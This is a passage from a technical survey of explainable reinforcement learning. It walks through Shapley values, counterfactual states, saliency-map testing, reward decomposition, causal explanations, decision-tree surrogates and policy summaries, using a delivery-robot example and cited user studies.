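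### Explaining the action, the value or the performance

Earlier researchers had applied the software package SHAP directly to agents. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that this work left unclear which quantity was being divided among the features. It could be the probability of an action, the agent's estimate of its return, or the return it actually earns. To divide up the return actually earned, they imagine an agent that cannot see some features in the current state. This agent takes each action with the real agent's average probability of taking it across the states that match the features still visible.

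The robot example shows how much the choice matters. The table gives explanations for the same state as before, in which a person is present and the battery is low. They assume that the four states are equally common.

| Number explained | Neither feature known | Both known | Person | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the long corridor | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 6 | 2 | −2.25 | −1.75 |
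| Return earned in this state | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |

The person's presence lowers the predicted return, because trips past people earn less reward. But observing the person raises the return the robot receives, because it can then avoid the short corridor. The −2.25 therefore doesn't measure how useful that observation is.

Beechey and colleagues found the same confusion in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every position. The Shapley values for this prediction are therefore 0 for every square, even when two of the opponent's marks force the agent to block. Their method for explaining performance gives those marks credit.

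Its results can also take some work to interpret. In a game where a taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a destination, seeing the destination had a negative effect on performance before the passenger was on board. An agent that saw the destination but not the passenger's location would tend to drive to the destination too early. The real agent sees both, so the negative effect describes an imaginary agent with missing information.

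The 2025 paper shows how much an explanation can depend on such assumptions. In its example, a sign at a junction gives a direction and a distance, and two vehicles both turn right when the whole sign is visible. The first uses only the direction and guesses if it is missing. The second turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance. For the first vehicle, the direction contributes 0.5 to the probability of turning right and the distance contributes 0. For the second, each contributes 0.25.

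Calculating Shapley values exactly requires considering every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train neural networks to estimate the values. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to the best possible result, gives the exact values for states that the agent visits. Real training may fall short of that, and the explanation would then include the estimating network's error.

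### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state explains why an agent did not take another action by showing what would have had to be different. For an agent that takes action a in state s, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) define it in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* as a state s′ that differs as little as possible from s and in which the agent takes a chosen alternative action a′.

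When a person is present and the battery is low, the robot takes the long corridor. Charging the robot would not change this choice, but removing the person would, so the counterfactual state is an empty corridor with a low battery. If the long corridor's return were 1.5 points lower, the robot would take the short corridor towards the person, and the nearest state in which it took the long one would have a full battery. An inspector would learn from that example that the robot's caution depends on its charge.

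For a robot with two features, one can find the counterfactual by trying every state. This is impossible with screen images, and changing pixels until the action flips may produce an image that looks like noise. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents* therefore uses a generative model, a network that learns to draw realistic game screens. An encoder condenses the current screen into a description that leaves out, as far as possible, which action the agent prefers. A search then looks for a small change to the agent's internal summary of the screen that would make the agent prefer a′. A generator draws a new screen from the description and the changed preferences. One example from Space Invaders shows how the screen would have to differ for the agent to shoot. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) develops this approach and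 evaluates whether the images look like real game screens.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) groups screens by the action the agent takes and treats the task as translating images from one group to another. It adapts StarGAN, a network that changes images from one category into another, to turn a screen on which the agent moves left, for example, into one on which it would shoot. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, and the researchers applied it to agents trained with three different algorithms. It produced the intended change of action more often than the earlier method, altered less of the screen and took less time. Some of its images still contained unnatural artefacts.

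People can test a counterfactual state more directly than a saliency map, by giving it to the agent and seeing whether the action changes. But if the action does change, they still can't tell which difference in the state caused it. If the generator moves an enemy and also adds a faint smudge, the smudge may be the cause. A counterfactual state should also differ from the original as little as possible, which depends on how one measures difference. Moving a small ball across the screen changes few pixels but may change the game completely.

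*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers had so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Turning saliency claims into experiments

The main challenge to saliency maps for agents concerns the explanations people base on them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first examined how researchers used the maps, and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims would be hard to test at all, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

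Atrey and colleagues rewrote such claims so that an experiment could contradict them: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, and this leads to a certain behaviour. They then changed the state of the game using their software, Toybox, which lets researchers move an object and have the game redraw the whole screen. Blurring a patch of the screen, by contrast, produces an image that the game would never draw. If the agent has learned a general concept, its saliency should follow the concept when the objects move. They tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

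In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through it. Saliency maps strongly highlight this tunnel. To test whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues moved the wall and tunnel sideways together. The tunnel became less salient when they moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the maps did not support the claim that it had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

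The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, might be using the displayed score to guide its route, since the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All of these changes affected the agent's rewards, to different degrees, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The agent did depend on the score in some way, but the saliency maps did not show when changing the score would harm the agent's performance.

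The third claim, which came from people watching the videos, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. The measurements did not support this. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was statistically significant for only two of the five enemies, and those two correlations were weak and in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all the correlations were close to 0.

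Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish them. The maps may still have described the agent's network correctly. In Breakout, the network may have been sensitive to those pixels in that part of the screen, and the error was to interpret this sensitivity as a concept of tunnels. The study covers only one kind of agent and two games, and a shifted wall may be unfamiliar to an agent that never saw one in training. The study is enough to refute a general claim about tunnels, but it does not measure how often saliency claims fail.

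Later work has mostly looked for ways to supply the additional evidence needed. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents a method called VisionMask and tests whether the objects it highlights matter by removing them. In a Mario game, removing a highlighted platform changed the agent's action from "jump right" to "jump". This confirms that the action depended on the platform, but not that the agent jumped in order to land on it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of saliency as mainly exploratory and aims to use it to measure systematically how agents' attention patterns develop. It cites a 2021 study in which agents' saliency maps came to resemble human gaze as the agents improved. Such trends do not depend on someone's interpretation of a single image, but a resemblance to human gaze is not evidence that the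 agent reasons as people do.

Greydanus and colleagues had already used their maps in the exploratory way that Atrey and colleagues recommend. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps suggested that the agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers examined the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Testing the methods without human judges

Several automated tests are meant to measure faithfulness. One replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned. Image researchers introduced this check in 2018 and found that some methods fail it. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied it to agents and, according to Saulières, recommends first working out which kind of perturbation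 suits the task. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), two gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, passed the randomization test and a related one on an agent that plays Minecraft. Passing the randomization test is not enough, however, because the maps of the tunnel in Breakout could pass it and still mislead people about what the agent had learned.

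A more demanding test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The choice of replacement is again a problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that zeroed or blurred inputs usually lie far from anything in the training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual, even if the explanation picked out nothing important. A generative model can supply realistic replacements, but that model must then be checked too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, adds that results depend on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them and which output the test measures. Neither paper is about agents, but tests on agents use the same operations and face the same difficulty.

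This makes it risky to rank methods by a single score. *XRL-Bench* (2024) makes comparisons easier to repeat by providing a common set of game environments and explanation methods. It scores the explanations mainly on fidelity and stability. Because nobody knows the network's true reasons, these scores can only measure how well an explanation agrees with a test.

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) therefore proposes testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself, whose workings are completely known. Researchers can compare the causes a method identifies with the ones that actually operate in the machine. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on a trained network. Success would be less conclusive, because the console runs on rules engineers wrote, and a network may combine information quite differently. The hint pixels, by contrast, test the method on a trained agent,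 but the researchers know only the one cause they planted.

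## Explaining a decision by its expected consequences

A saliency map or a set of Shapley values can show that the delivery robot took the long corridor because a person was present. Most people would also want to know that the person mattered because a collision was more likely in the short corridor. People usually explain each other's behaviour in this way. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites the psychologist Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to what someone intended.

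An expected consequence is something predicted to follow an agent's action, such as a reward or a later state. An agent that learns Q-values already predicts the total future reward for each action. The methods below recover details that this total leaves out, such as which kinds of reward it includes, when they will arrive and which events lead to them.

### Splitting the value by kind of reward

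Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write Qᵢ for the separate action value that reward decomposition gives each type of reward i. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, the method subtracts the values type by type:

Δᵢ(s, a, b) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

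A positive difference is a reason to choose a, and a negative one is a reason to choose b. The user sees a bar chart with one bar for each type. For the delivery robot, with a person present and a full battery, the differences are as follows.

| Type of reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Collision | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Energy | −2 | −1 | −1 |
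| Total | 6 | 3 | +3 |

Three bars are easy to read, but some games have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds that of all the disadvantages. The long corridor's disadvantages add up to 2, so its collision advantage of 5 is sufficient on its own. The explanation is then that the robot took the long corridor because of the lower collision penalty.

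The explanation also includes enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in the set is needed. The method adds up all the advantages in the set except the smallest, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds this sum. Suppose an action has advantages of 4 and 3 and disadvantages of 5 and 1. Both advantages are needed to outweigh the total disadvantage of 6. The explanation includes only the disadvantage of 5, because that is already more than the advantage of 4 could outweigh alone.

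The short form can hide how close a decision was. With a low battery, the energy difference is −3 instead of −1, so the disadvantages add up to 4. The collision advantage is still enough to outweigh them, so the explanation still cites only that advantage, although the long corridor now scores only 1 point higher instead of 3.

### Whose future the parts describe

The parts are only useful as an explanation if they describe the policy that the agent actually follows. Each Qᵢ learns from its own type of reward, by moving towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action in the next state. Algorithms differ in how they pick a′:

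- Decomposed reward Q-learning uses the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the values are stored in a table, the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy.
- An earlier method called HRA lets each part use the action that is best for that part alone. Each part then describes a different imaginary agent, one that cares about only one type of reward.
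- A variant of SARSA uses the action that the agent takes while exploring, mistakes included.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found a case of the HRA problem in a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. Standing directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. HRA calculated the value for gold as if the agent would go on to collect the gold, and the value for treasure as if it would still take the treasure. Moving up would have ended the episode with only the treasure, so hitting the wall looked better, but the agent's actual policy collected neither. The grid was small enough to calculate the true value of each part exactly. Over training, the values from the other two algorithms came to match these almost perfectly, while HRA's stayed far off.

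The researchers also examined an agent that had learned to land a spacecraft safely. Near the landing pad, its choices depended mainly on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. Here, the agent earned them for reducing speed and approaching the pad. The researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The finding is useful to developers because an agent that lands well for the sake of shaping rewards may be pursuing the wrong thing. These case studies are by the method's inventors and do not measure whether other people would draw the right conclusions from the bars.

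### Estimating the parts for a finished agent

A second network can be trained to estimate how much each type of reward contributes to a finished agent's expected return. It needs rewards recorded by type, or a way to calculate them from the log. It must also use the existing policy's choice in the next state, so that it estimates the consequences of this agent's behaviour rather than another agent's.

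The explanation also requires experience of actions that the agent avoids, which is harder to get. The robot's log contains no trips past a person in the short corridor, so the developer has to get them from a simulator or deliberate trials. Without them, the collision value for the short corridor is a guess based on other situations.

An estimate that accurately predicts outcomes can also misrepresent why the agent acted. Suppose the robot's own network overestimates the risk in the short corridor, so the robot acts as if the collision value were −12 instead of −6. A second network trained on actual outcomes would give −6, and the resulting explanation would describe the corridor correctly but hide the error behind the robot's choice. Comparing the sum of the estimated parts with the agent's own Q-value can reveal this problem. A matching sum does not prove that the split is right, though,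 because 10 − 6 − 1 and 8 − 4 − 1 both equal 3.

Yau and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of what an agent intended are impossible in general. They construct a small example in which an agent can take either of two routes and earn a return of 2 by both. The value is 2 whichever route the agent expects to follow, so nobody can work out the route from the value. Their conclusion is broader than this example supports. The example shows that a Q-value alone does not identify the future the agent expects, but someone who can run the policy in a simulator can watch which route the agent takes.

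Yau and colleagues' reply to the simulator is that it shows what will happen now, which may differ from what the agent learned in training. They therefore record the expected future during training, in what they call a belief map. The map H(s, a) holds the number of times the agent can expect to visit each later state and action, with later visits discounted. It learns by nearly the same rule as Q-learning, with visits in place of rewards:

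H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1 + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a))

The 1 adds a visit to the current state and action only, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing gives exactly the Q-value, as long as both tables start at zero. This is not guaranteed for neural networks.

One blackjack agent learned from a small, fixed set of past hands and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated the chance of going bust on another card. A simulation would not have revealed this error, because it deals cards at the true odds. Belief maps suit small problems like this one, whose states fit on a chart that people can read.

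### Splitting the value by time

A Q-value also doesn't show when the agent expects rewards. With a discount rate of 0.9, a value of 8.1 could stand for a reward of 8.1 at the next step or a reward of 10 three steps from now. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) change the part of the agent that estimates the return so that it predicts each of the next N rewards separately. The user can then see when the agent expects a reward and how large. If the only possible reward at some step is 10, an expected reward of 5 also means that the agent gives it a 50% chance. The user can also compare how two actions would change the expected rewards at each step, or find which parts of the input matter for near and distant rewards.

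For the delivery robot, such a split would place the possible collision penalty in the corridor and the delivery reward at the end of the trip. It would not show that one is for a collision and the other for a delivery, because the predictions are only amounts. Reward decomposition shows the kinds of reward but not when they occur, so the two methods complement each other.

### Following a chain of causes

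Rewards by themselves do not explain how an action leads to its result. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, therefore explain an action by a chain of causes that ends in a reward. They use the hand-drawn causal graph and fitted equations mentioned earlier. Each link in the graph belongs to an action, so they call the whole an action influence model. One equation, for example, predicts how many supply depots there will be after the agent builds one. A program uses the model in two ways:

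- To answer "why this action?", the program follows the links from the action to the rewards. It reports the first and last parts of the chain and leaves out the middle.
- To answer "why not that action?", it uses the equations to work out the conditions that would favour the other action, then reports where they differ from the actual ones.

In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, a user could ask why the agent did not build barracks. The agent had 1 supply depot, but the conditions for building barracks included having 3. The answer was that building a supply depot was more desirable, to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to cases where one action makes a later one possible, as when the delivery robot recharges so it can make its next trip.

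Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Each person watched five clips of the agent playing, and all but the group without explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

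| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People shown the causal chains scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given the list of variables (p = 0.034). Scores with the more detailed version did not differ significantly from those of any other group. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little from watching. Even the people shown the causal chains were far from predicting the agent reliably. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

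The researchers also checked whether a program could predict the agent's actions from the equations. It was right 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II*, but only about 57% of the time for a two-legged walking robot. The robot's actions are continuous (amounts rather than choices from a list), and the method cannot handle such actions accurately.

The causal model depends heavily on the people who draw the graph. They decide which variables exist and which count as goals.

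### Simulating the alternative

To explain an agent's choice, a program can simulate that choice and an alternative, then compare the results. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* describes a way to do this for whole courses of action. In its example, an agent on a grid must reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent moved up and then right instead of going right until it hit a wall and then up.

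The program first turns the user's alternative into a policy. It adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values that makes the suggested actions the most attractive ones:

Q(alternative) = Q(agent) + Q(user's suggestion)

The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent follows the suggestion at first and then returns to its usual behaviour. The program runs both policies in a model of the environment. Classifiers trained by the developers convert the resulting states into terms such as "next to a trap", and a sentence template lists the consequences that occur under only one policy. For the delivery robot, the explanation might be that the short corridor leads to an earlier delivery and a likely collision.

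The researchers showed 82 people pairs of ready-made explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured only preference, so it does not show that anyone understood the agent better.

A contrastive explanation leaves out what the two policies have in common, which should make it easier to follow, but the user has to keep the other policy in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with explanations of whole policies. Complete explanations were generally more effective than contrastive ones when the complete explanations were the same size or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrast is therefore worth including when it answers the user's question,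 but less so just to save space.

Continuous actions, such as setting a speed or a steering angle, are harder to explain by comparison because they have no obvious second-best option. A program can search for the smallest change to a series of actions that would have led to a better outcome. The changed series is called a counterfactual action sequence. The search needs a recorded run, a simulator and a way to measure how far two sequences differ. Suppose the delivery robot passes someone at speeds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 metres per second and brushes against their bag. The search might find that speeds of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 would have avoided contact. The user learns that the robot should have slowed down at the second step, but not why it sped up.

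### Naming what lies along the route

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, combine simulated routes with separate predictions for each source of reward. While the agent trains, a second set of models, called influence predictors, learns from the same experience. Each predictor learns how strongly one source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, affects each state:

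Uᵢ(s, a) = |rᵢ| + γ max Uᵢ(s′, a′)

The vertical bars make penalties positive, so U measures how strong an influence is, not whether it is good or bad. When a user suggests another action, the program simulates both routes, averages each predictor along each route and reports the predictors whose averages differ. In one example, the user reads that going down leads through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

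In an online study, 81 people saw three episodes in which an agent on a grid had to go up or down to reach its goal. The researchers arranged the first episode so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. Both later episodes were predicted correctly by 85.71% of people who received experiential explanations, 66.67% of those who saw the average Q-value of each route, 63.16% of those who saw a map of the agent's values, and 55% of those who received no explanation. With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant.

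The predictors agree with the agent less often than these results might suggest. Subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones gave the agent's action in 72% of cases, and a classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong.

The formula may partly explain the disagreement. Each predictor's value is calculated as if the agent will take whichever action leads most directly to that predictor's source of reward, the same flaw that Juozapaitis and colleagues found in HRA. The value for the stairs therefore applies to an agent that heads for the stairs. A high value means the stairs are within easy reach, which is a good reason for caution but is not the penalty the real agent can expect. The template uses "feels safer" to describe a lower average.

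### Showing the situation in which the agent would have done it

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use its predictions to train their policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state and is trained on the same experience played backwards. If a user expected a different action, the forward model predicts the state that action would have led to. The reverse model then generates an image of the situation that would normally have come before it. By comparing this image with the actual scene, the user can see what would have to change for the agent to act as expected.

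The researchers tested this on 70 people with agents that followed made-up coffee recipes in a small game world. In each of four scenarios, someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated images. Participants had to pick the right object and description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both. Those who saw the images were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who didn't. The group with the images also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group.

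The effect is large, but the study's design favours the method. The researchers trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The reverse model learned that layout too, so its images show roughly how the kitchen used to look. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but the study did not test this. The reverse model's training also does not ensure that the agent would choose the desired action in the generated situation. A developer would have to put the agent in that situation to check.

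### Does the agent act because of these consequences?

All of these explanations suggest that the agent chose an action because of what would follow. For an agent with decomposed rewards, a developer can test this directly. When a person is present and the battery is full, setting the collision values to 0 makes the short corridor worth 9 and the long one 7. The robot then changes its route, which shows that the collision values contributed to its choice. If the values come from a second network trained to explain a finished robot, changing them has no effect on the robot.

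Many agents do not calculate the value of their options when they act. Madumal, Alabdulkarim and Singh and their colleagues used only actor-critic agents in their user studies. In such an agent, an actor chooses the action and a critic estimates the expected return, which guides the actor's training. After training, the actor can choose without the critic. It may work like the robot in the first section that only checks for a person and never weighs the two returns. Yau and colleagues state that they do not try to understand the agent's internal computations.

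Researchers have found some agents whose networks represent future plans, so the assumption is sometimes correct. Confirming it for a particular agent requires evidence from inside the network, which none of the user studies above collected.

The distinction may not matter for predicting what the robot does on an ordinary day, because a well-trained policy usually picks the action with the best consequences. It matters when the policy picks a worse one. Suppose someone hangs a life-size poster of a person in the short corridor and the robot takes the long way round. A simulator would show no collision on either route, so it could not explain the detour. If the robot chooses by decomposed values, its collision value for the short corridor would show that it wrongly expected a collision there. But if it has only learned to turn away from anything shaped like a person, it took the detour without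 expecting a collision.

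## Explaining the policy as a whole

The explanations so far each cover a single decision. A manager deciding whether to let the delivery robot into a building needs to know how it behaves in general, including in situations that have not come up yet. Nobody can look through every state of a large policy, so any global explanation leaves something out. Researchers have tried training a readable copy of the policy, selecting revealing moments from its runs, drawing a diagram of grouped states, and tracing the behaviour back to the experience that shaped it.

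### Copying the policy into a decision tree

The simplest way to build a surrogate, or readable copy, is to record what the agent does and fit a decision tree to the records. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a better procedure called VIPER. They wanted policies whose safety they could prove, which is much easier for a tree than for a network. VIPER starts from a trained agent and its Q-values:

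1. Let the agent act for several runs and record each state with the action it took.
2. Draw a training sample from the records, picking states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree act for several runs. Record the states it reaches, but label each one with the action the agent would have taken there.
5. Add these to the earlier records and repeat from step 2.
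6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a final comparison.

Step 4 is needed because a copy's mistakes lead it to states that the agent never visits. The delivery robot's log, for example, doesn't show what to do after wrongly taking the short corridor towards a person. VIPER lets the tree make the mistake and then looks up the agent's action in the resulting state. The idea comes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. The agent's action may be a poor guide, though, if the agent never reached that state in training either.

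Step 2 samples states using the gap between the value of the agent's choice and the value of the worst action. The table shows the gaps for the delivery robot, and each state's share of the sample if all four states are equally common in the records.

| State | Gap in value | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor empty, battery low | 7 − 3 = 4 | 40% |
| Person present, battery full | 6 − 3 = 3 | 30% |
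| Corridor empty, battery full | 9 − 7 = 2 | 20% |
| Person present, battery low | 2 − 1 = 1 | 10% |

Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why it isn't enough to count mistakes. The states lie in a row, and the best policy moves left, then turns down at one particular state to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left matches it everywhere except at the turn, but gets no reward. A policy that always goes right hardly ever matches it, but reaches a reward almost as large at the other end. Counting mistakes favours the always-left policy, while weighting each mistake by the return it loses favours the always-right one.

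The trees performed as well or nearly as well as the networks. In the table below, a node is either a test or a leaf, and the returns in the first three rows are the highest possible.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

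To get a perfect score in Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that VIPER produces poor policies when a tree cannot approximate the original agent well.

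Bastani and colleagues also used a program to check whether the tree for simplified Pong could ever lose. It could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. They corrected the tree and then proved that it never loses. The original network had not failed in that case, although it may have had other faults that nobody found. A proof about the tree therefore does not carry over to the network.

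### Fidelity depends on which states people count

Fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate agrees with the agent, depends on how much each state counts:

F = Σ d(s) × match(s)

Here d(s) is the share of state s in the chosen distribution, and match(s) is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. The rule "always take the short corridor" had a fidelity of 96% on a log in which people were rare. Its fidelity is 50% if the four states count equally, and 0% on trips with a person present.

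Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* discusses several reasonable distributions of states. The states the agent visits are the obvious choice for a question about its normal behaviour. The states the surrogate visits when it acts will usually be different, because any action that differs from the agent's can lead it to different states. People can also pick the states that matter to their question. The manager, for example, would probably care most about trips with people in the corridor, however rare they are.

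### Replacing the agent or explaining it

Bewley mainly argues that researchers must decide what the surrogate is for. If the tree will replace the network, they should judge it by its own return. If the network stays in use and the tree only explains it, they should judge the tree by how well it matches the network. In that case, a tree that performs better than the network is a bad sign, because it may hide the network's weaknesses. Suppose the delivery robot turns away from a poster of a person, and a tree fitted to its behaviour correctly ignores the poster. The tree would control the robot better than the network does, but it would mislead anyone using it to predict what the robot will do under the network.

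In Bastani and colleagues' row of states, the policy that always moves right would likewise be a good replacement for the best policy and a terrible explanation of it. Bewley also gives examples from experiments. In one study of simulated driving, the largest trees matched the original policy in at least 99.9% of test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In a Mario game, a tree earned about 30% less reward than the agent it was trained to match, and doubling the tree's size made no difference.

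Bewley also criticises Bastani and colleagues for analysing the tree to prove things about the network, but their paper claims these proofs only for the tree. VIPER is better understood as a way to build a replacement for the network, and the returns in the table above do not show how often the tree and the network choose the same action. In Atari Pong, the network received the screen as input, while the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. If the network had relied on something else on the screen, such as the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted, the tree could not have revealed it.

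### Size against fidelity

For the delivery robot, a decision tree that tests only whether a person is present has three nodes and matches the robot's actions in all four states. But the tree leaves out the values of those actions, so it doesn't show that when a person is present, the choice is closer on a low battery than on a full one.

Larger policies rarely fit into such a small tree. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 31 nodes to draw with the opponent, 127 to win by 20 points and 769 to win by the maximum of 21. The largest tree contains 384 tests and 385 endings, too many to keep in mind at once.

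One option is to train several trees for different regions of the state space, as a method called MOËT does. Each tree can then be simpler, but the reader must also understand how the regions fit together. Another option is to accept a small tree and report where it fails. A manager could safely use a rule with 96% fidelity if it came with a warning that all its errors occur when people are present.

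### Summaries made of selected moments

A policy summary shows the agent in action, usually in short video clips. Most of what an agent does is routine, so the main problem is choosing what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the states in which the choice of action matters most according to the agent's Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, this importance score equals the gap that VIPER uses. The program runs the agent in a simulator and calculates the score at every step. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one if the new state's score is higher. Each clip also includes some steps before and after the chosen state for context. Amir and Amir made summaries of five 40-step clips from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man. These summaries helped people tell stronger agents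 from weaker ones.

If the delivery robot's summary has room for two states, it shows those with gaps of 4 and 3. Viewers see the robot take the short corridor when it is empty and the battery is low, and the long one when a person is present and the battery is full. Both actions are real, but the two states differ in both features, so viewers cannot tell which feature determined the robot's choice. They could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot takes the long corridor when it has energy to spare.

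Amir and Amir also developed a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which makes summaries more diverse by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already included. It would not help here. If similarity means the number of features two states share, the variant ends up with the same two states, because they are already as different as possible.

The summary also leaves out the state in which a person is present and the battery is low. The robot comes closest to driving towards someone in this state, but the state ranks last because it has the smallest gap. The summary also does not show how often each situation occurs. Amir and Amir recognise this as a problem, because people may give too much or too little weight to an event they have seen once.

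Another limitation is that the scores come from the agent's own values, so a poor agent may give low scores to states that people would consider important. Suppose the robot put the collision penalty in the short corridor at 3 instead of 6. With a person present and a full battery, both corridors would then be worth 6. The gap would be 0, so the summary would omit this state when an inspector most needed to see it. The score can also mislead when there are many actions, since the worst action may be one the agent would never come close to choosing.

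Other researchers have changed what the summary is meant to show. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares agents by showing where they disagree, because two agents of very different ability can have similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they behave alike in the most important states. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that states with a large gap are not necessarily good examples of what an agent should aim for. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses additional criteria to choose moments.

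*Toward robust policy summarization*, by Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, describes a way to choose examples from which people should be able to reconstruct the policy. It assumes that people infer the agent's goals from its behaviour and then predict what it will do in other situations. For the delivery robot, such a summary might show two trips on a low battery, one with a person present and one without. Viewers would then see that a person's presence can be enough to change the route. But Saulières reports that how well people reconstruct a policy depends on how they reason about it, as well as on the assumptions built into the summary.

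### Policy graphs

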